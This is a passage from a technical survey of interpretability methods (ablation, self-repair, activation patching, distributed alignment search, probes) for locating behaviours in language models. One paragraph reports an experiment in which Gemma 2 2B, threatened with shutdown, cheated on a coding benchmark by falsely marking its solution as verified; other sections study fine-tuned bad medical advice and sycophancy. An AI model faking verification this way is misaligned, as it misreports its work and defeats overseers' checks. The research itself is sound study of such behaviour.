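Suppose an attention head directly adds 4 to the correct token's logit, or score, but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 1.2. The difference of 2.8, or 70% of the head's direct effect, is self-repair. A researcher who looked only at the drop of 1.2 would underestimate the direct effect by a factor of more than three.

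Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in several model families, but it was partial and erratic. For the same head, self-repair could be negligible on one token and exceed the head's contribution on another, so that the ablation improved the prediction.

Some of this repair requires no reaction from later components at all. Before computing its scores, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the factor falls to S′ and everything that remains counts for more. If ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, and nothing else changes, then

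Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

Suppose the score is 20, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the score by 0.02 × 20 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.11, so a 2% change in length offsets almost four-fifths of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but they treat the figure as a rough indication.

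They also found neurons that cancel part of what an earlier head writes. If the head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often did much of this repair on any one token, but they differed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. A researcher who wants to ablate these neurons too would therefore need a different list for each prompt.

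Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that cancellation of this sort explains self-repair in general. They studied four models that judged statements true or false, and changed the activations of the neurons most responsible for the verdict in steps instead of all at once. If backups switched on when the signal disappeared, their contribution should stay flat for a while and then rise. Instead, the contribution E of most later units followed a straight line:

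E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here λ is the strength of the remaining signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (none) to −1 (reversed). "Own" is what the unit contributes without that signal, and γ is fixed for each unit. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units, of which 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A unit with a negative slope always opposes the signal, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. The proportion may not hold for other units, because they chose units that visibly promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

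Other evidence suggests that cancellation isn't the only mechanism. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. Heads that had been suppressing copied tokens almost stopped doing so, and backup heads added more and more of the missing signal. Cutting only the direct connections from those ten heads to the backups did not reproduce the backups' response.

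Self-repair usually shrinks an effect without hiding it completely, which limits how much of a failed prediction it can explain. In Gemma, patching the 256 toxic neurons reproduced 2.5% of DPO's effect. If later layers had undone 70% of the patch, and toxicity fell in proportion to what remained, the neurons would still account for only about 8% of the effect. Rushing and Nanda make a similar point about circuits, where a few components matter far more than the rest and so stand out even if self-repair hides a good part of their effect.

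Researchers can test for self-repair by holding later components at their normal outputs during the ablation. When Gong and colleagues did this to the backup heads in GPT-2 small, removing the name movers did much more damage. If the behaviour has a known direction, a simpler check is to measure the projection onto it just after the ablated block and again near the end of the network. If the projection falls and then recovers, later components have repaired it. If it never fell, the researchers probably ablated the wrong neurons.

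### The replacement value

Ahmad and colleagues' scale for λ also shows why the choice between zero, mean and resample ablation can decide the result. Suppose a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its opposite, and let m be the midpoint between them. Replacing the activation with v then gives

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

Suppose the activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on a false one, so that the midpoint is 3:

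| Replacement value | λ on the true statement | λ on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the midpoint) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4.5 (the mean of a dataset with mostly true statements) | 0.75 | −0.75 |

Only setting the neuron to the midpoint removes its signal from both statements. Zero ablation more than reverses the signal on the true statement and makes it 50% stronger on the false one. A researcher who tested only false statements would see the verdict get stronger and might conclude that the neuron weakens the verdict. Mean ablation leaves three-quarters of the signal on the true statement.

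Ahmad and colleagues report that one neuron in a Llama model, and two in each of three other models, account for 53 to 57% of the verdict. They measured this by setting the neurons to λ = −1, which reverses their signal. If the Llama neuron were the only source of the verdict, reversing it would have moved the verdict from 7.78 to −7.78. The verdict moved to 3.67, about a quarter of the way. That is still a large effect for one neuron out of more than 450,000, and good evidence that single neurons can matter. But if the effect is proportional to the change in the signal, removing the neuron's signal would lower the verdict by about 26%, not 53%.

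A replacement value far from a neuron's normal range can also make a behaviour look more distributed than it is. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compares zero and mean ablation of the components outside a circuit. The circuit needed more components to perform well with zero ablation than with mean ablation, probably because zeroing even an irrelevant component can disrupt relevant ones later in the model. Zero ablation can also hide an effect. Rushing and Nanda found a head in Pythia-160M that helped to predict the correct token, yet setting its output to zero sometimes raised that token's score, because this shrank the residual stream and LayerNorm then scaled up what remained.

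*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces a component's output with the constant that reduces the model's performance least. If performance still falls, a badly chosen constant can't be the reason, so the method is a good way to confirm that a component matters. It is a weak way to show that a component doesn't matter, because the best constant may do much of what the component does. After a null result, trying several replacement values is more informative. If zero, mean and resample ablation all leave the behaviour intact, the choice of value probably doesn't explain the null result.

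### Thresholds and coarse measures

Suppose a behaviour occurs whenever the projection onto its direction is at least 3, and the projection is normally 10. Deleting neurons that supply half of the projection lowers it to 5, so the behaviour doesn't change. Even deleting neurons that supply 7 of the 10 units would have no visible effect. Directional ablation would still remove the behaviour, because it reduces the projection to zero. The geometric account predicts this pattern, even though a few neurons supply most of the projection in this example.

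Behaviours that researchers count as present or absent are especially prone to this problem. In the layer-by-layer refusal experiment, the model refused almost nothing whether the researchers used one direction at every layer or a different direction for each. But a continuous score for the model's tendency to refuse was considerably lower with the single direction.

Accuracy has the same weakness, since it changes only when the model's top answer changes. In most blocks of the image classifier that Kousar and Zia studied, accuracy fell no more after an ablation than after a control disturbance of the same size. The probability of the right answer differed between the two in almost every block. In one block, accuracy was lower after the ablation than after the control, but the probability was higher. Researchers should therefore measure the projection and the probabilities as well as the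 behaviour, and state in advance which measure they will use to test the prediction.

A small sample can hide an effect, just as a threshold can. A difference that isn't statistically significant may be zero or may be uncertain, so Kousar and Zia used an equivalence test. Before their main runs, they decided to count differences below 0.1 percentage points as negligible. They then checked whether the whole confidence interval lay within that margin. Few ablation studies of language models set such a margin, and without one it is unclear how large an effect a null result rules out.

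### Damage from any disturbance

An ablation may also damage the network simply by changing its activations, whatever the ablated component was computing. Replacing a block's output x with its average x̄ adds the vector x̄ − x to the residual stream. As a control, Kousar and Zia added the same numbers in shuffled order. For example, if an ablation would add (3, 0, −1), the control might add (−1, 3, 0), which has the same length but no longer matches what the block computed.

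In the smallest version of MambaVision, the real ablations and their controls lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount. Averaged over 12 blocks, the difference in accuracy was −0.016 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. Ablating a single block in this model lowered accuracy by only 0.34 points on average, which left little room for a difference. In DeiT-Small, a classifier that uses only attention, some real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their controls, so the test can detect damage specific to a block's content.

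When Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks of MambaVision at once, performance fell by 20.6 points. It fell by only 7.8 points when they instead added noise that matched the six disturbances in size and in how they lined up with one another. Most of the damage therefore came from losing what the blocks do as a group, even though ablating them singly had looked almost the same as adding noise. MambaVision is a vision model, so the figures may not carry over to language models, but the same control would work for neurons. Researchers would add a random vector of the same length as the ablation's change, at the same layer and token position.

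### One component or several

The expected size of a single component's effect depends on how the model does the task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares two tasks that differ only in one rule. A Qwen model fine-tuned for these tasks reads a series of moves and writes the state after each one. The state includes a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. One task takes its rule for updating this bit from the quaternion group and the other from the dihedral group, which are mathematical structures with eight elements each.

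The researchers reversed the bit in the residual stream without changing the written text. The model then applied the next move to the altered bit in 80% of cases in the quaternion task and 91% in the dihedral task, compared with about 2% after a random edit. To find how the bit reaches the next step, they blocked attention edges one at a time. An attention edge lets one token position read from another in a particular layer. Blocking one edge removed 94% of the edit's effect in the quaternion task. The same edge was the strongest in the dihedral task, but blocking it removed only 24% of the effect.

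Shih and colleagues decided in advance that a single component must remove at least 80% of the effect to count as responsible for it. No component in their search of the dihedral task met that standard. They warn that applying it to a distributed pathway would misreport the pathway as a failure, so they set a separate standard for groups of components. Removing at least 70% of the effect would count as strong evidence, and removing 40 to 70% as partial evidence.

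Blocking four edges together removed 68.7% of the edit's effect, which Shih and colleagues report as partial. This was more than the sum of the effects of blocking each edge separately. On their measure, the edit's effect is about 0.8 with nothing blocked. Blocking the four edges reduced it by 0.53, compared with a median of 0.06 for 1,000 random sets of four edges. They chose the four edges on two samples of the data and confirmed the result on eight others, so selection is unlikely to explain it.

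In both tasks, the hidden bit takes up only one or two dimensions of the residual stream. A compact direction can therefore occur with either a concentrated or a distributed route, and a small group of components may together produce most of the effect even if each has a weak effect alone. However, the 80% and 70% standards are conventions for attention edges, so researchers who ablate neurons would have to set and justify their own.

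### When steering works and suppression does not

Predictions about directions can fail too. In experiments on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, the prompt described seven failed attempts at a coding benchmark and a threat of shutdown if the eighth also failed. The model could try again honestly or cheat by setting a variable that falsely marked the solution as verified. Without steering, it cheated in 26% of runs. Steering towards directions for calm and confidence raised the rate to 44%, and steering away from them lowered it to 4%. The experimenter also trained probes on the model's responses and subtracted the resulting directions, including one that predicted cheating, throughout the text. In five of six comparisons, the rate of cheating changed by less than ten percentage points.

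The failed prediction is weaker evidence against the geometric account than it seems, because the steering and the suppression used different directions. A probe can predict cheating by detecting something that merely accompanies it. Related probes, trained on activations from before the response, did well within one experimental condition but fell to about chance on new conditions, so they had probably learned to recognise the conditions. Steering away from another direction, which represented whether an action was authorised, did reduce cheating in most of the situations tested. The samples were also small, with 30 to 50 responses per condition, so the difference in each comparison was uncertain by 20 to 25 percentage points, nearly as much as the original rate of cheating.

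Steering along a direction can induce a behaviour even when ablating that same direction fails to suppress it. If an activation's projection onto the direction is normally 0.2, ablation removes only 0.2, but an experimenter who is steering might add 10.

Shih and colleagues measured such a gap in two tasks, putting verbs into the past tense and translating English into Spanish. Their steering vectors produced 54% and 82% of the effect of a reference intervention that replaced the activations in all later layers. But the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the change that normally occurs in the model's activations when the prompt demonstrates the task correctly. When scaled down to that length, they produced less than 2% of the reference effect. If steering along a direction produces a behaviour but ablating the direction doesn't disrupt it, the direction can cause the behaviour, but the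 model may not normally use it to do so.

### How much weight a null result deserves

A null result counts as evidence only to the extent that it is more likely under one account than under the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a distributed and a localised mechanism seem equally likely at first. If the mechanism is distributed, deleting a small set of neurons has a 0.9 probability of giving a null result. If it is localised, the probability is 0.4, roughly the 41% chance that one of the five assumptions fails. After a null result,

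P(distributed) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) = 69%.

That is a modest change from 50%. With the same numbers, a successful ablation would be stronger evidence. Its probability is 0.6 if the mechanism is localised and 0.1 if it is distributed, so it would raise the probability of a localised mechanism to 86%.

A positive control makes a null result more informative. The researchers apply the whole procedure to a case where they know what it should find, such as the neurons for verb agreement in the same model. If the procedure finds those neurons and deleting them disrupts agreement, the ranking method, the replacement value and the measure all work in at least one case. Redundancy and self-repair may still differ between behaviours, so the researchers also need to ablate groups of neurons and hold later components fixed. If these checks lower the probability of a misleading null result from 0.4 to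 0.1, a null result raises the probability of a distributed mechanism to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%. To reach 0.1, each of the five assumptions would need about a 98% chance of holding.

Repeating the experiment helps only if the repetitions could fail for different reasons. Without the extra checks, two independent null results would raise the probability to 84%. If both experiments used the same faulty ranking, the second would add almost no evidence.

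Which account a null result favours also depends on what happens to the projection. The table assumes that the researchers deleted the neurons with the largest contributions to the direction and that the behaviour hardly changed:

| Projection after deleting the neurons | Effect of directional ablation | What the null result favours |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by the small amount predicted and stays there | Removes the behaviour | The geometric account |
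| Falls a lot, then recovers in later layers | Removes the behaviour | Neither, because later components repaired the loss |
| Falls a lot and stays low | Removes the behaviour | Neither, because the behaviour may need only a small projection |
| Falls by any amount | Also leaves the behaviour intact | Neither, because the direction or the measure may be wrong |

Even the result in the top row applies only to the neurons that write the direction. A few neurons in later layers might still read it and turn it into output, as eight neurons do for verb agreement in Pythia-1b. Researchers would have to ablate those neurons separately to check.

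## What activation patching can settle

Many of the problems with ablation come from the replacement value. Activation patching takes this value from another run of the model, so it is one the component produces. Patching can also restore a behaviour, which ablation can do only indirectly.

### One pair of prompts, two experiments

Makelov, Lange and Nanda explain activation patching with landmarks in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The Eiffel Tower prompt is the clean prompt and the Colosseum prompt is the corrupted one. Let m be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", and suppose m is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one.

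To test whether a component is sufficient, the researcher restores its clean activation in the corrupted run:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the component's activation.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, but replace the component's activation with the stored one.
3. Let the rest of the network respond, and measure m.

If m rises from −4 to 2, the patch has restored (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 75% of the difference. To test whether the component is necessary, the researcher inserts its corrupted activation into the clean run. If m then falls only from 4 to 3, the score on the same scale is (3 + 4)/8 = 0.875. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) normalises both tests in this way, so a score of 1 always matches the clean run and 0 the corrupted run. A high score after restoring the clean activation shows that the component is sufficient,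 and a low score after inserting the corrupted one shows that it is necessary.

The component in this example is largely sufficient but hardly necessary. That is what one would expect if a second component also carries the city. With two components A and B, the tests come apart as follows:

| How the model uses A and B | Restore A in the corrupted run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | "Paris" returns | "Paris" stays |
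| It needs both | "Rome" stays | "Paris" is lost |

A researcher who only inserted corrupted activations would miss redundant components, and one who only restored clean ones would miss components that work together. Running both tests therefore gives evidence about redundancy that a single ablation cannot.

The two runs can even share a prompt. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) pairs a run in which the model answered correctly with one in which it hallucinated on the same prompt, and copies the residual stream at one step from each run into the other. It also includes controls to test whether any correct-looking activation, or any change of state, would have the same effect.

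### What patching fixes and what it leaves

Like mean ablation, patching tests only what varies between inputs, so it leaves the model's grammar and general competence intact. But it can't show whether the model depends on a neuron that responds to questions about location, because its activation is the same on both landmark prompts.

Patching from an opposite prompt also reverses a neuron's signal instead of removing it (λ = −1 on Ahmad and colleagues' scale), so the effect can be twice as large as that of removal.

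Self-repair is still possible, since later components respond to a patch as they do to any other change. Patching also creates a new difficulty, because the rest of the network is still processing the other prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a clean value may be incompatible with its corrupted surroundings, and advises combining patching with ablation, new prompts and control patches of unrelated states. Patching many components one by one also takes a lot of compute, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out, so researchers often rely on gradient estimates such as RelP.

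### Neurons, heads and directions

Researchers can patch an entire layer, one head, one neuron or a single direction. To patch along a direction v of length one, they change only the projection:

h′ = h + (p − h·v)v,

where h is the activation in the current run and p is the projection onto v in the other run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) observes that patching one neuron is a special case, in which v lies along that neuron's axis. The same operation can therefore test both accounts.

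The three neurons in the invented example in the first section wrote (7, 1) to the residual stream. Let that be the clean run, and suppose that on the corrupted prompt neurons 1 and 2 are silent and neuron 3 fires at 1, which gives (1, −1). The possible patches into the corrupted run are:

| Copied from the clean run | Residual stream | Projection onto d |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, −1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (3, −1) | 3 |
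| Neuron 2 | (3, 3) | 3 |
| Neuron 3 | (3, −3) | 3 |
| All three neurons | (7, 1) | 7 |
| The projection onto d | (7, −1) | 7 |

If a behaviour sits in a few neurons, copying their activations into the corrupted run should restore most of it. If it sits in a direction, it should return when only the projection onto that direction is copied, even though every neuron up to that point keeps its corrupted activation. The toxic-neuron experiment tested the first prediction by patching in average activations from a trained model.

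Patching an attention head does not cleanly test either prediction, because a head is an identifiable part, as the anatomical account requires, but can write in many directions at once.

### Copying 17 heads between two models

An experiment from August 2026 patched activations between two models instead of between two prompts. One was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, and the other was the original model before fine-tuning. The experimenter ran both on the same question and copied the original model's activations into the fine-tuned one. The search covered 784 attention heads and 224 groups of neurons, included a check for damage to answers on science questions, and selected 17 heads and no neuron groups.

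Another language model, which did not know which version had written which answer, then judged the replies to 36 new medical questions:

| Version of the model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned, 17 heads copied from the original | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Fine-tuned, three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |

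The direction came from the difference between the two models' average activations on medical prompts. Removing it helped, but much less than copying the heads. This gap doesn't settle whether the behaviour sits in identifiable components or in a direction, because the comparison is uneven. Each head's output in this model has 128 dimensions, so the patch can change 17 × 128 = 2,176 numbers at a token position, while directional ablation changes only the projection onto one direction. The ablation also sets that projection to zero, which may not be its value in the original model. A fairer test of the geometric account would copy the original model's projection onto the direction, or onto a subspace of several dimensions.

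The experimenter also added the direction to the original model to test whether it was enough to produce bad advice. On multiple-choice questions, the model's preference score for safe answers fell from 25.1 to −0.2, while a random direction of the same size lowered it only to 19.9. The effect on written answers was smaller. Of 15 replies, 14 were safe before the intervention, 9 with the direction added and 12 with the random one. Only two replies were unsafe with the real direction, against one with the random direction. Most of the apparent effect on the text could come from the general disturbance of adding any direction of that size.

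These numbers are small, and each condition used a single random seed. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 27 and 10 safe answers out of 36, but it could explain the gap between 9 and 12 out of 15. When the experimenter repeated the search on a Llama model, it seemed to fail until they loosened the limit on side effects. Copying 14 components then raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original.

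Restoring normal activity in the 17 heads largely restores normal behaviour, but this does not show that fine-tuning changed those heads. Patching was, if anything, slightly less effective on the parts whose weights had changed most (a rank correlation of −0.17). The experiment also does not show that the heads are sufficient to cause bad advice, because the experimenter reports no patch of the fine-tuned heads into the original model. Copying 17 random components raised the multiple-choice score by 1.5, against 8.0 for the chosen heads, but this control is incomplete because the judge assessed no text from the random set. Patching the chosen heads also changed the score on science questions by 4.3, so some of their effect may be unrelated to medicine.

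### How a patch can wake a dormant pathway

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to improve on a mean-difference direction by searching for the direction that works best. It starts with an arbitrary direction, patches along it between many pairs of prompts, and measures how far the output moves towards the other prompt's answer. It then adjusts the direction by gradient descent to increase that movement, and repeats the process.

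Makelov and colleagues showed that such a search can succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between the clean and corrupted prompts but is causally disconnected, meaning that no later component uses it. The second is zero on both prompts, but changing it would affect later components, so it is dormant. Let the clean activation be (1, 0) and the corrupted one (−1, 0). Copying the whole clean activation into the corrupted run changes only the first coordinate, so the output stays the same.

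Now patch only along v = (0.71, 0.71), which lies halfway between the two axes. The projections onto v are 0.71 and −0.71, a difference of 1.41, so the patched activation is

(−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now 1, a value that neither prompt produces, and this affects later components. The patch moved a difference from a coordinate that no later component uses into one that normally never varies. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that v carries the information.

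MLP blocks offer plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, the output matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so the space of neuron activations has at least 2,304 dimensions in which changes have no effect. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on one such block, using the task in which the model has to complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. The patches came from sentences with the two names in the opposite order, and a successful patch should make the model prefer the wrong name. They repeated the search in the residual stream just after the block, and measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name:

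| What they patched | Within the MLP block | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its causally disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

A value above 100% means the model, on average, came to prefer the wrong name. Patching the learned direction within the MLP block had a large effect, although patching the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. When the researchers replaced the block's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is hard to explain if the original search had found something the block had learned.

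The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. It also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that the name-copying heads are most sensitive to. Makelov and colleagues therefore regard patching in the residual stream as less prone to the illusion, because everything that earlier layers send forward at a token position has to pass through that stream. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice, and also chooses subspaces based on whether they are nearly independent of one another rather than on the size of their effect.

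### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, accept in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that such patches occur, but reject the word "illusion". They consider it normal in distributed representations for a direction to overlap with dimensions the output ignores, and think a well-supported example would be interesting evidence of latent causal structure.

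Their technical objection uses Makelov and colleagues' own toy network. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third value carries the signal. If the input is 1, replacing h₃ with its value for an input of 5 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching between the same inputs along the direction halfway between the first two axes gives (3, 2, 1), which also outputs 5. Makelov and colleagues call the second patch illusory.

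Wu and colleagues then applied the test from the table above to the h₃ direction. Removing its causally disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector gives an output of only 1.8, so the test would reject the direction that everyone agrees is right. This result depends on the vector's length. A patch along a direction requires a vector of length one, and patching along the rescaled vector gives an output of 5, so h₃ passes. The illusory direction passes too, because its remainder points exactly the same way. With or without rescaling, the test does not separate the two directions in this network. It may still be informative in a real MLP block, whose output has hundreds of dimensions instead of one.

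Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The direction in the MLP block cut the preference for the right name by 46.7%, but it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half and the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a cut of 46.7% is still large for one component, since three like it would reliably change the answer. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, they fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to make the model answer one prompt with the other prompt's answer, and that it probably doesn't work for any other fact.

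Their own experiments examine which model components write a direction. One direction in the residual stream changed the answer in about 70% of cases. In the attention layer that seemed to supply most of this information, no direction within a single head changed any answers, and the two most important heads together changed fewer than 20%. They conclude that the information is spread across heads. But counting changed answers misses partial contributions, so a head that scores zero may still contribute.

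### Where the dispute stands

Both sides agree that a learned patch can change the output where patching the whole activation does not. They disagree about how to interpret this result, and two studies from late 2026 have made that question easier to measure.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses the effect of patching the whole activation as a reference, because it involves no training. The paper proves that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the two-dimensional example above, patching along v changes the second coordinate by +1, and patching along the perpendicular direction, (0.71, −0.71), changes it by −1. The sum is zero, which is the effect of patching the whole activation. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

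Searches that optimise for a large effect tend to find parts of an activation that have a larger effect than the whole. In six small models, the direction found by DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared. In a published example, one version of Tigges and colleagues' sentiment direction, trained with DAS, scored 109.8% on a scale where the whole activation scores 100%, although a repetition with three random seeds gave a range that included 100%.

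At 4,300 places, patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect even in its most favourable context, but DAS still changed the output, usually by a small amount. Tanyel and Ayvaz advise researchers not to treat such an effect as evidence that the network uses that place, but they leave open whether to call it an illusion or a latent ability. They also found that patching along a mean-difference direction usually has an effect close to that of patching the whole activation. This is reassuring because much of the geometric account relies on such directions, but the result concerns patching and may not carry over to steering or ablation.

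Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for dormant pathways directly. To four pretrained models they added pathways that were silent on every test prompt, so they knew which patches relied on them. On a task about "he" and "she", 81 to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on the added pathways when these pushed neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on neurons outside their normal range. In an unmodified Qwen model, the figure was about 30% for verb agreement, but only when the search was barred from the directions that most plausibly carry the information.

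The two studies are compatible because Liu and Chen's test examines neurons at the final token, while much of the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured ran through changes in attention. The test was also unreliable when a planted pathway kept every neuron within its usual range. Measuring how unusual the patched activation is cannot replace this test. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags patched activations that lie far from the normal distribution, but Liu and Chen found that this kind of distance gave inconsistent results across models and tasks. Two other distance measures did worse than chance on the pronoun task for every model.

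A learned direction is good evidence about the model's own mechanism only if patching the whole activation at the same place also has an effect. If patching the direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, the excess should not count as evidence. For working out where a behaviour normally sits, this comparison matters more than whether we call the location a set of neurons or a direction.

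### Why a successful edit does not show location

Editing a model's weights raises the same problem. Researchers have used patching to find the layers that store a fact, then edited a weight matrix in those layers so that the model would, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the edits worked even in layers where the fact did not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues point out that the edit adds a fixed vector to a block's output whenever the input matches a pattern, which is approximately the same as changing the block's activations along one direction. They argue that a dormant pathway in almost any MLP block between the relevant components could therefore make the edit work.

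The strongest demonstration comes from *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), which revisited a method for making a model's answers more truthful. The method uses probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a model with 7 billion parameters, then steers those heads towards truthful answers. With ordinary steering vectors, the chosen heads worked much better than random ones, which seemed to confirm the location. But a steering vector can be a poor way to edit a given head, so the study used pairs of truthful and untruthful answers to optimise an edit for each set of heads. Editing only the chosen heads then worked about as well as training all the heads, but in many cases editing 16 random heads did too.

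Sixteen heads may leave too much freedom for a test of localisation. The study then trained edits for 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them were each as effective as training all the heads. None of the five stood out in the probing results. Since several heads each suffice, success at one cannot show that truthfulness sits there.

This result does not show that truthfulness is spread out, either. A trained edit can install a behaviour wherever the later layers will respond to it, so its success is weak evidence of where the model normally produces that behaviour. The same caution applies to trained steering vectors, and therefore to the geometric account. Copying activations is more reliable because the copied values come from the model and are not tuned for effect. The evidence for the 17 medical heads has this advantage, although the experimenter chose the set by its effect on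 multiple-choice questions.

### Behaviours spread over a long answer

A behaviour such as sycophancy has no single token to score after a patch, and the medical experiment shows how far a score on fixed choices can diverge from what the model writes. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, extend patching to such cases. In their sycophancy task, a user shares a haiku and asks for a critique. One prompt mentions that the user loves the haiku, and the other that the user hates it. The model first writes a full answer to each. The researchers then run it on the first prompt with one attention head patched from the second, and compute

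effect = log P(critical answer) − log P(favourable answer).

Each term adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so small shifts accumulate. If a patch makes each of the 100 tokens in the critical answer 2% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 7 times as likely (1.02¹⁰⁰). The researchers rank the heads by this effect and steer with the highest-ranked ones, and a separate model evaluates the resulting text.

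They tested three models on sycophancy, refusal and writing in verse, using 50 pairs of prompts for each. Overall, heads chosen by patching steered the models better than heads chosen by probes or at random, but with exceptions. The rates of success at making one Qwen model less sycophantic were:

| Steering method | Heads chosen by patching | By probes | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a mean difference | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
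| Replacing with a mean | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| A trained edit | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

For verse in the same model, replacing activations with a mean worked in 45% of cases with the heads chosen by probing and in 20% with those chosen by patching. The averages also understate how much the choice of heads matters, because they include settings that steer half or all of the heads, where the choice makes little or no difference. Ranking heads by zeroing them was usually worse than ranking them by patching, which supports using real activations as replacements.

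The method finds heads that influence a long answer, and it could rank neurons in the same way. As it stands, it does not show how many neurons write the behaviour's direction. Steering random heads also reduced sycophancy, with a 64% success rate, so steering can work from many places in the model.

### Results that would separate the accounts

Researchers could use three patches to test whether a given behaviour sits in particular neurons or in a direction. They would first use separate prompts to choose a small set of neurons, those whose contributions to the direction differ most between clean and corrupted runs, and confirm that patching the whole residual stream restores the behaviour. They would then copy values from the clean run into the corrupted run in three separate tests: the neurons' activations, only the projection onto the direction, and the neurons' activations with the projection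 held at its corrupted value.

| Neurons copied | Projection copied | Neurons copied, projection held | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restores most | Restores most | Restores little | Both accounts: a few neurons write the direction |
| Restores little | Restores most | Restores little | The geometric account |
| Restores most | Restores little | Restores most | The anatomical account: the direction is a by-product |
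| Restores little | Restores little | Restores little | Neither, for this set and this direction |

The third patch changes the neurons while holding the projection fixed. If the neurons no longer restore the behaviour, they had been acting through the direction, but if they still restore it, they have another route to the output.

A further patch could test the geometric account's central claim, that the projection has the same effect on later layers whichever neurons produced it. Researchers would look for two clean prompts on which different neurons produce the same projection, and copy the projection from each in turn. If the account is right, both copies should work equally well.

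Subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b comes closest to the first row, because a few neurons write the subject's number and a single dimension carries it. For toxicity, patching the 256 best-aligned neurons restored little of training's effect, which suggests that this set belongs in the second or fourth row. Patching the projection alone would show which.

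## What probes can settle

Unlike ablation and patching, which change what a model computes, a probe only reads the model's activations. It can show that information is present at some point in the network, but not that later layers use it. Researchers still rely on probes for both the neuron and direction accounts, because one kind of probe produces a direction and another produces a short list of neurons.

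### Dense and sparse probes

Most probes use logistic regression. The probe multiplies each activation xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products and a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

P(behaviour) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

Training adjusts a probe's weights until its probabilities fit a set of labelled examples. In a dense probe, nearly all the weights are nonzero, and together they define a direction, as in the toxicity probes of Lee and colleagues. A sparse probe can use only a few of its inputs. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes with at most k nonzero weights on the neurons of seven Pythia models, to detect more than 100 properties of text. With k = 1, the probe is a threshold on one neuron.

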